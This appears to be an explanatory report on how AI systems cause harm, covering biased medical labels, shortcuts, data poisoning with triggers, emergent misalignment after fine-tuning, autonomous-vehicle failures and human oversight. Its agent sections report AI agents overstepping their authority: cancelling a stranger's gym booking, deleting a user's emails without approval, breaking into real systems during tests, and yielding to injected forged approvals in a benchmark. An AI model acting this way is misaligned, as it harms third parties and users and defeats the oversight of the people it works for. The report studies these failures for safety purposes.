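Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. They choose these patients with commercial software that, by industry estimates, scores roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used products through the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software automatically selected patients with scores in the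 top 3%.

The hospital wanted to know who needed care, but insurance claims do not record need, so the developers used the next year's medical costs as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in. This was reasonable because sicker people usually cost more to treat, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty reaching care, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts costs correctly will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

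At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. A simulation replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software did not use race as an input, so deleting race from the data would not have helped.

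Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their labels. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. The share was 21.0% when the label was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

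Changing the label removed most of the bias, which is strong evidence that the label caused it. The amount of harm is less clear, because the study measured who was selected for the programme, not who became sicker without its help. The approach also assumes that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme.

### Hidden confounding: the asthma patients

Correct labels can also mislead a model. In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one system, which produced readable rules, learned a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

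In the records, fewer pneumonia patients with asthma died because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well. Without hospital care, they are at much higher risk. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. This is a case of *confounding*, in which a factor that the model does not take into account distorts the relation between a feature and the outcome.

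Suppose 50 of 1,000 asthma patients died after intensive care, but 200 would have died if they had been sent home. A model trained on the hospital's records learns a 5% risk of death. To decide whom to send home, the hospital needs the risk of death at home, which is 20% and appears nowhere in its records.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an *AUC* of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers still decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew how to fix the asthma problem, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually intensive treatment, the networks might treat pregnancy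 as lowering a patient's risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma, because they could correct it by changing one number.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients. Their model adds up a separate risk score for each feature and for some pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each score as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too, but did not confirm it.

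### A shortcut: recognising the hospital

A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts a disease label in the training data but has no real connection with the disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) looked for shortcuts in models that read chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of those from the other two sources.

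A model trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH could therefore do well by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from. A separate network did this correctly for more than 99.9% of test images from the two. It could use the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but most other parts of the image also contained clues. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. The trained model scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. In Indiana it scored 0.815.

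To test whether models used this shortcut, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients each. In every dataset, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
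| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on data from the hospitals it was trained on. The more the rates differed, the better the model scored on data from those hospitals and the worse it scored in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that dataset contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the pattern is what one would expect if the model were using the shortcut.

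Training on data from a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from those taken on the wards with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one set of images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

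The same fault reappeared in models meant to detect COVID-19. The models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half their predictive performance on images from outside hospitals. The researchers had expected images from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts, but models trained on such a dataset failed in the same way. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found high accuracy on images from familiar sources but poor accuracy on images from new ones.

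### Invented and unrepresentative cases: Watson for Oncology

In the 2010s, IBM sold a program called Watson for Oncology that recommended cancer treatments. IBM executives said that its advice drew on data from real patients. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reported on slides that an IBM health executive, Andrew Norden, had presented inside the company in 2017. According to the slides, doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had instead trained the system on "synthetic" cases of patients they had made up. One or two doctors chose the treatments for each type of cancer, and the number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer.

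Even a random sample of 106 real patients would have about a one-in-three chance of including nobody with a complication that affects 1 in 100. Doctors who invent cases can include rare complications on purpose, but only the ones they think of.

Norden's slides gave the example of a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug that can cause fatal bleeding and carries a warning against giving it to patients with severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the recommendation came from a test, not a real patient's care, and the slides did not mention harm to any patient. According to Fortune (2018), IBM replied that the report was neither accurate nor timely.

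The hospital also defended the use of synthetic cases, arguing that treatment standards change quickly and old records can teach outdated medicine. That is a fair point, but a synthetic case has no real outcome, so it teaches a system what a doctor would prescribe but not whether the treatment works. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a version of an earlier STAT investigation, described the product as "Memorial Sloan Kettering in a portable box". Doctors abroad complained that its advice favoured American patients and methods.

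Later studies support that complaint. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson, most of them from China and South Korea. In one Chinese study, Watson agreed with local doctors on 96% of ovarian cancer patients but only 12% of stomach cancer patients. A South Korean study found 88% agreement on stomach cancer. Some disagreements arose because Watson recommended drugs that were unavailable locally or that patients' insurance did not cover.

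Agreement between Watson and the doctors does not show who was right, since Watson may sometimes have given better advice. Watson is also weaker evidence about machine learning than the other cases, because IBM built much of it from guidelines and expert rules. STAT's report does not trace the bevacizumab recommendation to any particular gap in the training cases.

### Why the usual test misses the fault

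Developers usually split their data at random, train the model on one part and test it on the rest. Zech and colleagues, for example, kept back 20% of their Mount Sinai and NIH patients for testing. This method can reveal that a model has merely memorised its examples, because memorised answers do not help with new patients. But it misses any fault that runs through all the data, because the test set has it too.

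In the hypothetical asthma example, the developers might keep back 300 of the 1,000 patients for testing. These patients also went to intensive care, so about 15 of them would have died, and the model's estimate of 5% would look exactly right. If another model gave 20%, the correct risk for patients sent home, its estimate would look four times too high. The developers would reject the better model, and testing on 30,000 such patients would make them more confident in that decision.

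The care-management software would have passed for the same reason. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the model would look almost unbiased in a test against costs. IBM's evidence for Watson came largely from studies of how often it agreed with doctors, and Norden's slides described these studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024) notes that developers of X-ray models still often test them only on patients from the same population as the training data.

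### Language models: narrow bad data with broad effects

In the medical cases, bad data about a task led to bad decisions on that task, but in language models the damage can spread to unrelated tasks. Developers often adapt a general language model by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. On a small set of selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original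 never did.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the unsafe behavior, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the examples presented it as educational. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the behavior, and its apparent purpose must matter too.

Betley and colleagues suggested that the model picks up a "malicious persona". On this view, a malicious assistant would write code with hidden security holes, and a model that learns to imitate such an assistant will do so on other subjects too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises this explanation as vague. It also describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that making a model misbehave in general is easier than making it misbehave on only one task. The two explanations are compatible, since a general habit of harming users may be simpler to learn than a habit of harming them only when writing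 code.

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Typically, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the usual rule, counting an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Different cut-offs would give different rates. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open-weight models, using 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very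 different ways, so a developer cannot tell from a single rate what to guard against.

It is also hard to say which questions are unrelated to the training data. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studies a related effect, in which the harmful examples are in the prompt and the model receives no extra training. The researchers started with 64 broad questions and had only 35 left after removing those close to finance, physical danger, medical safety, illegality or people in acute distress. A model trained on bad financial advice has generalised if it gives bad medical advice, but this is less surprising than if it starts praising dictators.

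Evidence on reversing emergent misalignment has also changed. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but the researchers found that this was largely because responses in the good and bad datasets differed in length. After they evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the same models repeatedly. Good data can therefore repair a model, but the repair may not last if the model later trains on bad data. The researchers also found that small changes in the training data had large effects, and concluded that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied.

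These experiments give a hospital that fine-tunes a chatbot on medical advice a reason to test it on other subjects too. But in most of them the researchers chose harmful data on purpose, so the results do not show that a few mistakes in a hospital's records would make a chatbot harmful to its users.

### Finding and repairing faulty data

The easiest remedy is to document where the examples came from, who labelled them and which groups are missing. A hospital that knew Watson had been trained on 106 invented patients for ovarian cancer could have asked better questions before buying it. The COVID-19 shortcut study recommends routinely reporting details about patients, hospitals and image processing, so that experts can predict likely shortcuts. But developers can only document what they have noticed, and nobody at Mount Sinai would have listed the inverted colours as a risk before seeing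 them.

A *label audit* checks whether the label measures what the developers care about. The best example is by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found the fault, tried other labels and greatly reduced the bias. They could do this because they had medical records as well as insurance claims, which outside researchers rarely get. A new label can have the same flaw as the old one. For example, a count of chronic conditions includes only the illnesses a doctor has diagnosed, so people who seldom see a doctor may still look healthier than they are.

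Subgroup testing measures a model's performance separately for different groups of patients. It works only if the label is sound. Comparing Black and White patients by cost would have shown almost no problem, whereas comparing them by illness revealed a large one. Testing the pneumonia model on asthma patients alone would have made its mistaken prediction look correct. Small groups also give imprecise results, as the 39 pneumonia cases from Indiana did.

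External test sets, which come from places that supplied no training data, are the best defence against shortcuts specific to one hospital. For *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), researchers trained models on one UK dataset and tested them on patients from Leeds and from Spain. They also compared results by patient characteristics such as smoking history and checked for confounding by changing which patients counted as positive.

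Testing a model on data from other hospitals will not reveal a fault that every hospital's data shares. Zech and colleagues give the example of collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a tube in the chest. A model may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would then score well at any hospital that treats the condition, but miss the untreated patients in the emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

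Interpretable models can expose such faults because an expert can see what the model has learned. They need not be less accurate than other models. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, a standard method that is much harder to inspect. However, that dataset had only 46 features. Zech and colleagues' X-ray model had nearly seven million parameters, and they describe the available methods for explaining such a model's predictions as inexact. An expert must also recognise a pattern as wrong, which is easier for asthma than for a history of chest pain. If the label measures the wrong thing, an interpretable model's graphs will still accurately show how each feature relates to that label.

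A hospital that can do only one of these checks should usually check the label, because subgroup and external tests both depend on it.

### Accident or poisoning?

An attacker can create any of these faults by *poisoning* the data, that is, adding or changing training examples so that the model learns something harmful. Suppose a dosing model recommends twice the correct dose of a drug. Clerks may have entered weights in the wrong unit, or an intruder may have altered the records. If the resulting examples are the same, the trained model will be too, so examining it cannot show whether the fault was deliberate. Similarly, a careless developer could collect thousands of examples of insecure code by accident, or an attacker could plant them.

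Investigators have to check the data's history. They can compare the training copy with the original records. If the originals contain the same wrong weights, the error probably arose when staff entered them. If only the copy is wrong, a person or a program changed it later. A *cryptographic hash*, a stronger kind of checksum, can show whether the file has changed since a given date, and access logs can show which account changed it. Evidence of a change does not prove an attack, because a faulty conversion program could also have made it.

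The pattern of errors offers weaker evidence. Mixed-up units should affect every drug dosed by weight. Poisoned examples might affect only one company's drug, or they might share a *trigger*, such as an unusual phrase, and make the model misbehave only when it appears. But accidents can look just as selective, like the inverted X-rays from one department, and a careful attacker can imitate random mistakes. A hospital that kept no logs or original records may never find out whether the bad data was an accident or an attack.

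In both cases the hospital has to correct the data, retrain the model and test it on data from a source the fault could not have affected. After an attack, it also has to block the intruder's access and check what else they changed.

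## What else makes an AI system unsafe when nobody attacks it?

A model trained on good data can still cause harm if its designers overlooked a situation it later encounters, or gave it a goal whose wording doesn't match what they intended. An *AI agent*, a system that takes actions through tools such as email or a web browser, may do more than its user asked. It may also act on real computers as though they were simulated.

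### Harm when every part works

According to BSI, the ISO 26262 series of standards for road vehicles deals with system failures, such as a dead sensor. ISO (2022) published a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm that a vehicle can cause while every part is working. It covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency can be in the specification, which describes what the vehicle or one of its parts should do and may leave out a situation. It can also be in performance, as when low sun blinds a camera.

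Installing a spare is the usual protection against broken parts, but it does little for SOTIF. The software company itemis points out that a second camera of the same type has the same weakness as the first, so the same glare blinds both. A different kind of sensor may help. Analyzing how each part could fail will also miss a hazard that involves no failure.

ISO 21448 sorts the situations a vehicle may meet by whether the engineers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely.

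| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car stops at a red light, as tests confirm | The car drives into floodwater, and its engineers know it |
| **Unknown** | The car copes with an odd junction that nobody tested | The car would hit something that nobody thought to test |

Engineers deal with a known unsafe situation by improving the vehicle or keeping it out of that situation. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving, and each one they find becomes a known problem they can work on. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024 Review* describes the aim as making the set of unknown unsafe situations as small as possible. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, developers need evidence that the car behaves safely in known situations and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones.

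That second kind of evidence is hard to get. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 10 million miles. A test of one million miles has a 90% chance of missing it, but a fleet that drives two million miles a week will meet it about every five weeks. If there are 1,000 different situations this rare, a car will meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average. Finding and fixing 100 of them increases that average to only about 11,000 miles. The unsafe set can also grow after testing if conditions on the road change, which is a form of drift.

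### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, gives the full account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

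The car's radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). The software then changed its classification of her several times, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Predicting where something will go depends on what it is, since a vehicle usually stays in its lane and a person crossing the road does not. The software could not predict her path because its classification kept changing. Herzberg was crossing away from any crosswalk, and investigators said the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Streetsblog, 2019). KPBS (2019) reported that the system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely.

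At 40 mph, for example, a car covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds but only about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds. Stopping from that speed under hard braking takes 20 to 25 metres. The radar data therefore came early enough, and a second radar would not have saved Herzberg. The gap was in the specification, which was written as if pedestrians always followed the rule to cross at crosswalks. People cross elsewhere every day, but the design left out this well-known situation.

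The design was one of several causes. Tempe police concluded that the human supervisor behind the wheel was watching a television programme. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's impairment and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing as contributing factors.

### A stopped school bus

In a more recent case, two reasonable features of Waymo's robotaxis conflicted. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus, and stay stopped, while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. The robotaxis do this, but they also have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that predicted other road users' behavior in a new way. Some cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus then calculated that they might be in its way, or in the way of another priority vehicle, and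 drove past the flashing lights.

Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. The software's features for priority vehicles had not caused this problem until the new predictions fed into them. Testing those features and the predictions separately would probably have missed it. Waymo's engineers did not know what the combination would do near a school bus.

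The first known event was on 22 September 2025. Engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped took priority over clearing the road. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

Fixing one known cause of a hazard can leave other causes in place. Waymo cars continued to pass school buses after the recall. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with no one inside stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils in Austin, Texas. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). This failure differed from the one behind the recall because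 the car waited for an answer and then acted on a wrong one.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix for school bus violations was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had found came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

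Most of the incidents came after the fix, which shows that the fix did not end the problem, but this does not tell us how much it helped. The fault was on the road for about two months before the fix, while the period after it could be as long as a year. If the cars drove equally far each month, a fix that prevented three quarters of the incidents could still leave more of them after it than before.

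When engineers cannot yet make a car handle a situation, they can keep it away from that situation. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. The same day Waymo restricted driving at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It also restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars might enter closed construction zones at speed, according to a recall letter from NHTSA. Such restrictions work better than a warning in a manual because Waymo owns the cars and controls where they go, but they still depend on predicting where the water or roadworks will be.

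### A goal that misses the purpose

Engineers can list the things a car should do at a school bus, but people usually give an AI agent a goal in a sentence or two and leave it to find the means. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, warns that agents may engage in *specification gaming*, which means finding loopholes that technically achieve an objective but conflict with what the user intended. ASD connects this with a case that Australia's ABC News reported in August 2026.

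The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* describes a man named Andrew who used Anthropic's Claude to book gym classes through OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate other software. The agent found that the booking system would accept reservations months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had cancelled the booking of the person in first place, as a test, and that he was now third.

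Andrew told the agent to undo this, but it could not. The agent had been able to remove a stranger because the booking system didn't check a user's identity before cancelling a reservation. The system did check identity before letting a user make a reservation or join a waitlist, so the agent could not put the stranger back.

Moving up the list was a stand-in for what Andrew presumably wanted, a place in the class without wronging anyone. Let r(a) be how well an action a satisfies the wording of a request, and v(a) how well it serves the request's purpose. If the agent can only wait, ask the gym or choose another class, the action with the highest r also has an acceptable v. The security flaw adds an action with a higher r and a much lower v, and an agent that maximises only r will choose it. A request that is harmless when an agent sees three options can therefore become harmful when a more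 capable agent finds a fourth. The developers of the care-management software made the same mistake in the training data when they chose cost as the label for illness.

One remedy is to limit how an agent may reach a goal as well as stating the goal. Graham Barlow of TechRadar now tells every agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. Unlike a list of forbidden tricks, these instructions cover loopholes he has not thought of, but they only work if the agent complies.

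The wording of the request may not have been at fault in the gym case. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) places the cancellation after Andrew asked to move up. In that case, he set a goal that no legitimate feature could meet, as the security researcher Florian Roth argued. The Next Web, citing ABC, reports that the first cancellation happened before he had asked for anything. If so, the agent went beyond its task, and better wording would not have helped. The public evidence comes from Andrew and his messages with the agent. The booking-software company would not discuss the case, and Anthropic did not respond to ABC.

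### Agents that exceed their instructions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents do things their users did not authorise. Their test, AuthorizationBench, starts from 44 real cases collected from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents and research papers. They turned each case into a task and varied the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286 tasks in ten fields, including health, law and finance.

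The tests covered four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) at low and high reasoning effort. Each model ran at both effort levels in three *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to its tools, for a total of 24 configurations. Every task ran once in each configuration, for 6,864 runs in total.

Each task has an "authorization contract" with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions the instruction does not cover. A run counts as a violation if the agent takes any action on the list, whether or not it finishes the task or does any damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent that posts a question under the user's name commits a violation, even if the answer solves the problem.

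Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the runs using a full record of the agent's actions and, for work on files, automatic comparisons of the files before and after. A person checked 100 runs without seeing the model's verdicts and reached the same verdict on 97. In one disagreement, the agent was supposed to send a booking agent the dates of some shows but also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The person called this a violation, but the model treated the extra details as context.

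The researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions possible to test whether an agent would refrain from doing things it could do but had no permission to do, such as deleting a file. If the sandbox had blocked the deletion, a low violation rate would have measured how well the block worked. They also checked that an agent could finish every task without a violation, so no task forced the agent to commit one.

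Agents went beyond their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 at high effort, both in OpenAI's harness. The rate was almost the same, 19.1%, among runs in which the agent completed the task. The comparisons in the table show the share of runs with a violation.

| Comparison | Violation rates |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
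| Violation would do direct harm / would not | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Benign pressure / malicious injection | 23.5% / 17.6% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The third row compares 87 pairs of tasks that differ in the source of the pressure. A *malicious injection* is text that an outsider plants where the agent will read it, such as a forged approval or a direct command. Benign pressures are ordinary features of work: a vague instruction, an urgent-looking item next to the assigned one, or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The benign version led to more violations with all four models, although the gap for GLM 5.3 could be due to chance.

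A developer who tests an agent only against attackers will therefore miss many of its violations. Attacks may still be at least as dangerous, because the benchmark used fixed injections, while a real attacker can try new wordings until one works and will aim for the most damaging action.

Because the agents chose when to consult the user, the lower violation rate among those that did does not prove that making agents ask would prevent violations. Suppose the limits are obvious in 500 of 1,000 runs. Agents ask in 250 of these, and they overstep in 10% of runs whether or not they ask. In the other 500 runs the limits are vague, so agents ask in only 50, and they overstep in 30% of runs whether or not they ask. The agents that asked would have 40 violations in 300 runs (13%), and the others 160 in 700 (23%). These rates are close to the actual ones, even though asking made no difference in this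 example. The same kind of confounding made asthma look protective in the pneumonia records.

After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and field, agents that asked the user still had 40% lower odds of a violation. They warn against reading this as cause and effect, because the adjustment doesn't account for differences between tasks within a field, and because the "user" was another model that always answered and refused every forbidden proposal. A busy person might not reply, or might approve the request without reading it. A better test would randomly assign agents to ask or not to ask, with real people answering.

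Zhang and colleagues also write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. That claim is too strong, because every task in the test is based on a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and each puts some pressure on the agent to do so again. The rate for everyday tasks should therefore be lower. Other features of the test lower the measured rate. The judge looked only for the listed actions, and the five-minute limit was too short for problems that build up over days. The 6,864 runs are also far from independent, because they all come from the same 44 cases.

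### Lost instructions and mistaken surroundings

An agent can overstep because it no longer has the instruction that set the limit. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in an overflowing inbox to delete or archive. The agent began deleting them instead, as ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* (2026) reported. According to Yue, the inbox contained more text than the model could hold at once, so the software condensed the earlier conversation and dropped the instruction to wait for approval. AuthorizationBench lists this as a benign pressure, in which a large but ordinary collection of material crowds out an early detail that set the limits of the task. Yue's request was clear, and rewording it would not have solved the problem, because a rule that exists only in a conversation can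 be lost when the software condenses that conversation.

Agents can also be wrong about where they are acting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration in part, but also judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

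### How common is each cause?

Several organisations collect reports of harm involving AI, but counting their entries by cause may be unreliable because, as the gym case shows, an entry depends heavily on the collector. AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* dates the event to 30 April 2026, more than three months before the news reports, so a count by publication date would put it in the wrong season. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) comes from a monitor that uses AI to write its summaries, and lists the harm as unfair access to classes. Guide 51's definition of harm covers health, property and the environment, so it excludes losing a place on a waitlist.

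Counts of the same problem also vary with who is counting. When the regulator, NHTSA, opened its first school-bus investigation with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it had one incident on file, which it had learned about from the media. It thought there had very likely been others, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Waymo later linked 12 citations to the software fault, while school authorities in Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 violations between them. These totals cover different places and periods, and they also depend on how closely the buses were monitored. The bus in the January incident had cameras that film passing cars, and a bus without them would have left less evidence.

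A collection of incidents contains only those that somebody noticed and reported. If one cause produces 1,000 incidents and 1% of them reach the collection, while another produces 20 and half of them do, both will have ten entries, although the first cause is 50 times as common. The bias probably favours dramatic failures. People immediately notice a deleted database or a car beside a school bus, but a dose that is slightly too high because of faulty training data may look like the natural course of an illness. The 44 cases behind AuthorizationBench have the same weakness because they come from public sources in English.

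Turning a count into a rate also requires knowing how often the system faced the situation. Waymo's 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or roughly 14 million miles of driving, which is less than one per million miles. But most of those miles did not involve a stopped school bus. If the cars met one every 10,000 miles, they received a citation in slightly under 1% of those encounters, and if they met one every 100,000 miles, in about 9%. A comparison with people needs the same information about human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin that morning, but a collection of AI incidents would have no reason to include them.

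Incidents are also hard to sort by cause, because many have several. The Tempe crash involved a design gap, an inattentive supervisor and weak state oversight, so a database that allows one cause per entry would have to drop two of them. When an incident involves an agent, investigators may need the full record of its messages and actions to tell a badly worded goal from a lost instruction, and news reports rarely include that record.

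Incident collections are better evidence that a kind of failure can happen than of how common it is, and a well-documented case can show how it happens. They also give a minimum count, provided the reports are true, and supply material for tests, as the 44 cases did for AuthorizationBench. Estimating how common a cause is requires the operators' own records, including every time a car correctly waited for a school bus.

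## How well does human oversight prevent harm?

*Human oversight* means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop an AI system. It prevents some harm, but often much less than the people who rely on it assume. Reviewers have to notice an error in time and be able to act on it, and they also make errors of their own.

### Before, during and after the action

People can oversee an AI system before it acts, while it acts or afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls these positions "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop". A pharmacist who approves each order from a dosing system is in the loop. A nurse who watches a pump that adjusts its own dose, and can switch it off, is on the loop. A committee that reviews past overdoses and can change or withdraw the system is over the loop.

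| | Approval before each action | Supervision with power to interrupt | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The proposed action and the evidence for it | The system's current state and any warning signs | Full records, including what happened to the patient |
| Competence | Can judge the case without the system's answer | Can recognise a failure and take over | Can find patterns across many cases |
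| Time | Enough to check each case | Enough between the first sign of trouble and the harm | Reviews frequent enough to prevent many repeats |
| Authority | May refuse, even if this causes delay | May stop the system without asking anyone | May change or withdraw the system |
| Way to stop or undo | The system waits for an answer | A stop control that leaves things in a safe state | A way to reverse the action or repair the damage |

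Human oversight can fail if the person isn't paying attention, misjudges the situation, or learns of the problem too late. The supervisor of Uber's test car in Tempe could have braked but was watching television. Waymo's remote worker had the authority to keep the car waiting behind the school bus but misjudged what the bus was doing. Andrew learned of the cancelled gym booking too late to undo it.

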